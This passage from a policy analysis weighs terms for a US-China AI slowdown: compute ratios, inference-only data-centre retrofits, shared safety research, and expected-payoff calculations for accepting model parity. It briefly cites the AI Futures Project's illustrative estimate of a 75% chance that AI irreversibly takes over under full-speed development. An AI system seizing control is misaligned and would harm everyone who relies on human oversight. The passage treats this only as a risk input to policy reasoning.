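years to parity = 8 ÷ (Chinese pace − yearly rise of the ceiling).

If Chinese labs gain 7 points a year, they reach parity in 14 months under a fixed ceiling, in two years if the ceiling rises by 3 points a year, and in four years if it rises by 5. If the ceiling rises by 7, the gap never closes, so China would have to watch the schedule closely. In the five-year example, both countries do better with a rise of 3 points a year than with a fixed ceiling. The payoff is 15 instead of 0 for the United States and 23 instead of 8 for China. These gains depend on the extra capability being safe. The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting domestic limits in a similar way, with the United States regulating if China does and relaxing its limits if China speeds up.

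Keeping its lead in compute may be the best compensation the United States could get for accepting parity in models. With equal models, it could still run roughly six to ten times as many copies as China. An equal limit on total compute would remove that advantage. A limit on compute growth that kept the present ratio would be easier for Americans to accept, but it would block China's plan to catch up in chips.

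Better technology might make this trade easier. The AI Futures Project wants research on "inference-only retrofitting", which would modify data centres so that they could run models but not train them. If inspectors could rely on these modifications, the United States could let China buy more chips for running models without helping it train new ones. Retrofitting would also leave less compute ready for a sudden race if the agreement broke down. The project has also proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to address that danger, though it considers this less important for a slowdown in one country.

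The United States can protect its models against copying without China's consent, and it has good reason to do so before any talks. But including that protection in a treaty would work against parity. If Chinese labs could neither learn from American models nor do their own research, the treaty would keep them second, an outcome Salib thinks they will refuse. A treaty with strong protection would therefore have to let Chinese labs do research up to the ceiling or give them paid access to American models.

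The AI Futures Project favours making all AI research public under an international deal, because inspectors could then check it more easily and companies would gain less from discoveries they had to share with rivals. It doesn't recommend that the United States do this alone. How much the United States would lose by sharing its research depends on whether China would have stolen the methods anyway.

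A narrower version would cover only safety research. For domestic regulation, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies eventually devote about 25% of their compute to safety work and publish the code and results, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Both countries could adopt this rule without settling who leads. It would also help leaders see what the other side is doing about safety. When they can't, they "will understandably assume the worst", Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes in a column carried by Jewish World Review.

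### When parity costs less than a race

None of these terms would persuade an American leader who thinks AI development is safe and the lead is secure. The argument for accepting parity is that the alternative is an uncontrolled race, which may be worse than losing a lead of some months. The American payoffs in the table at the start of this section omit only this danger.

Suppose the chances of a steady lag, a widening lag and a Chinese overtaking are 70%, 20% and 10%. The average American payoff without a freeze is then

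0.7 × 110 + 0.2 × 210 + 0.1 × 30 = 122.

The joint cap is worth 0, so the United States should sign only if the cap prevents an expected loss of more than 122 points. If a disaster would mean a loss of 300 points, as in the Chinese example, and the cap would rule it out, the United States should sign once it puts the chance of disaster above about 41%. Under the same assumptions, China's threshold is only 2.5%, because it gives up much less by signing. If a disaster would mean a loss of 3,000 points, which may be closer to how people value avoiding extinction, the thresholds fall to 4% for the United States and 0.25% for China.

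The two governments could therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about the deal. The same reasoning also explains why Americans are so divided about a freeze. The AI Futures Project illustrates its proposals with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly if companies go at full speed, and around 40% if they slow down as much as they can while staying ahead of China. People who believe figures like these should readily accept parity with China, but those who put the risk at a fraction of a percent should refuse.

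The case for a deal is stronger if the American lead is likely to disappear anyway. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued after DeepSeek-R1 that Chinese advances made collaboration the rational American policy. If China has a 50% chance of overtaking, a 40% chance of keeping a steady lag and a 10% chance of falling further behind, the average payoff without a freeze falls from 122 to 80. The United States should then sign if the chance of a 300-point disaster is at least 27%, rather than 41%. But the lag has been roughly steady since early 2025, so it is hard to argue that the lead is about to disappear.

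Signing also carries a risk that the arithmetic doesn't include. If the agreement collapsed after Chinese labs had caught up, the United States would no longer have a lead that let it slow down carefully on its own. That is a strong reason for Washington to insist on good inspection and on keeping its advantage in chips.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. But China gains more from an American pause than from a joint one, so Beijing might drag out the talks. Announcing an end date in advance would limit how much China could gain by waiting.
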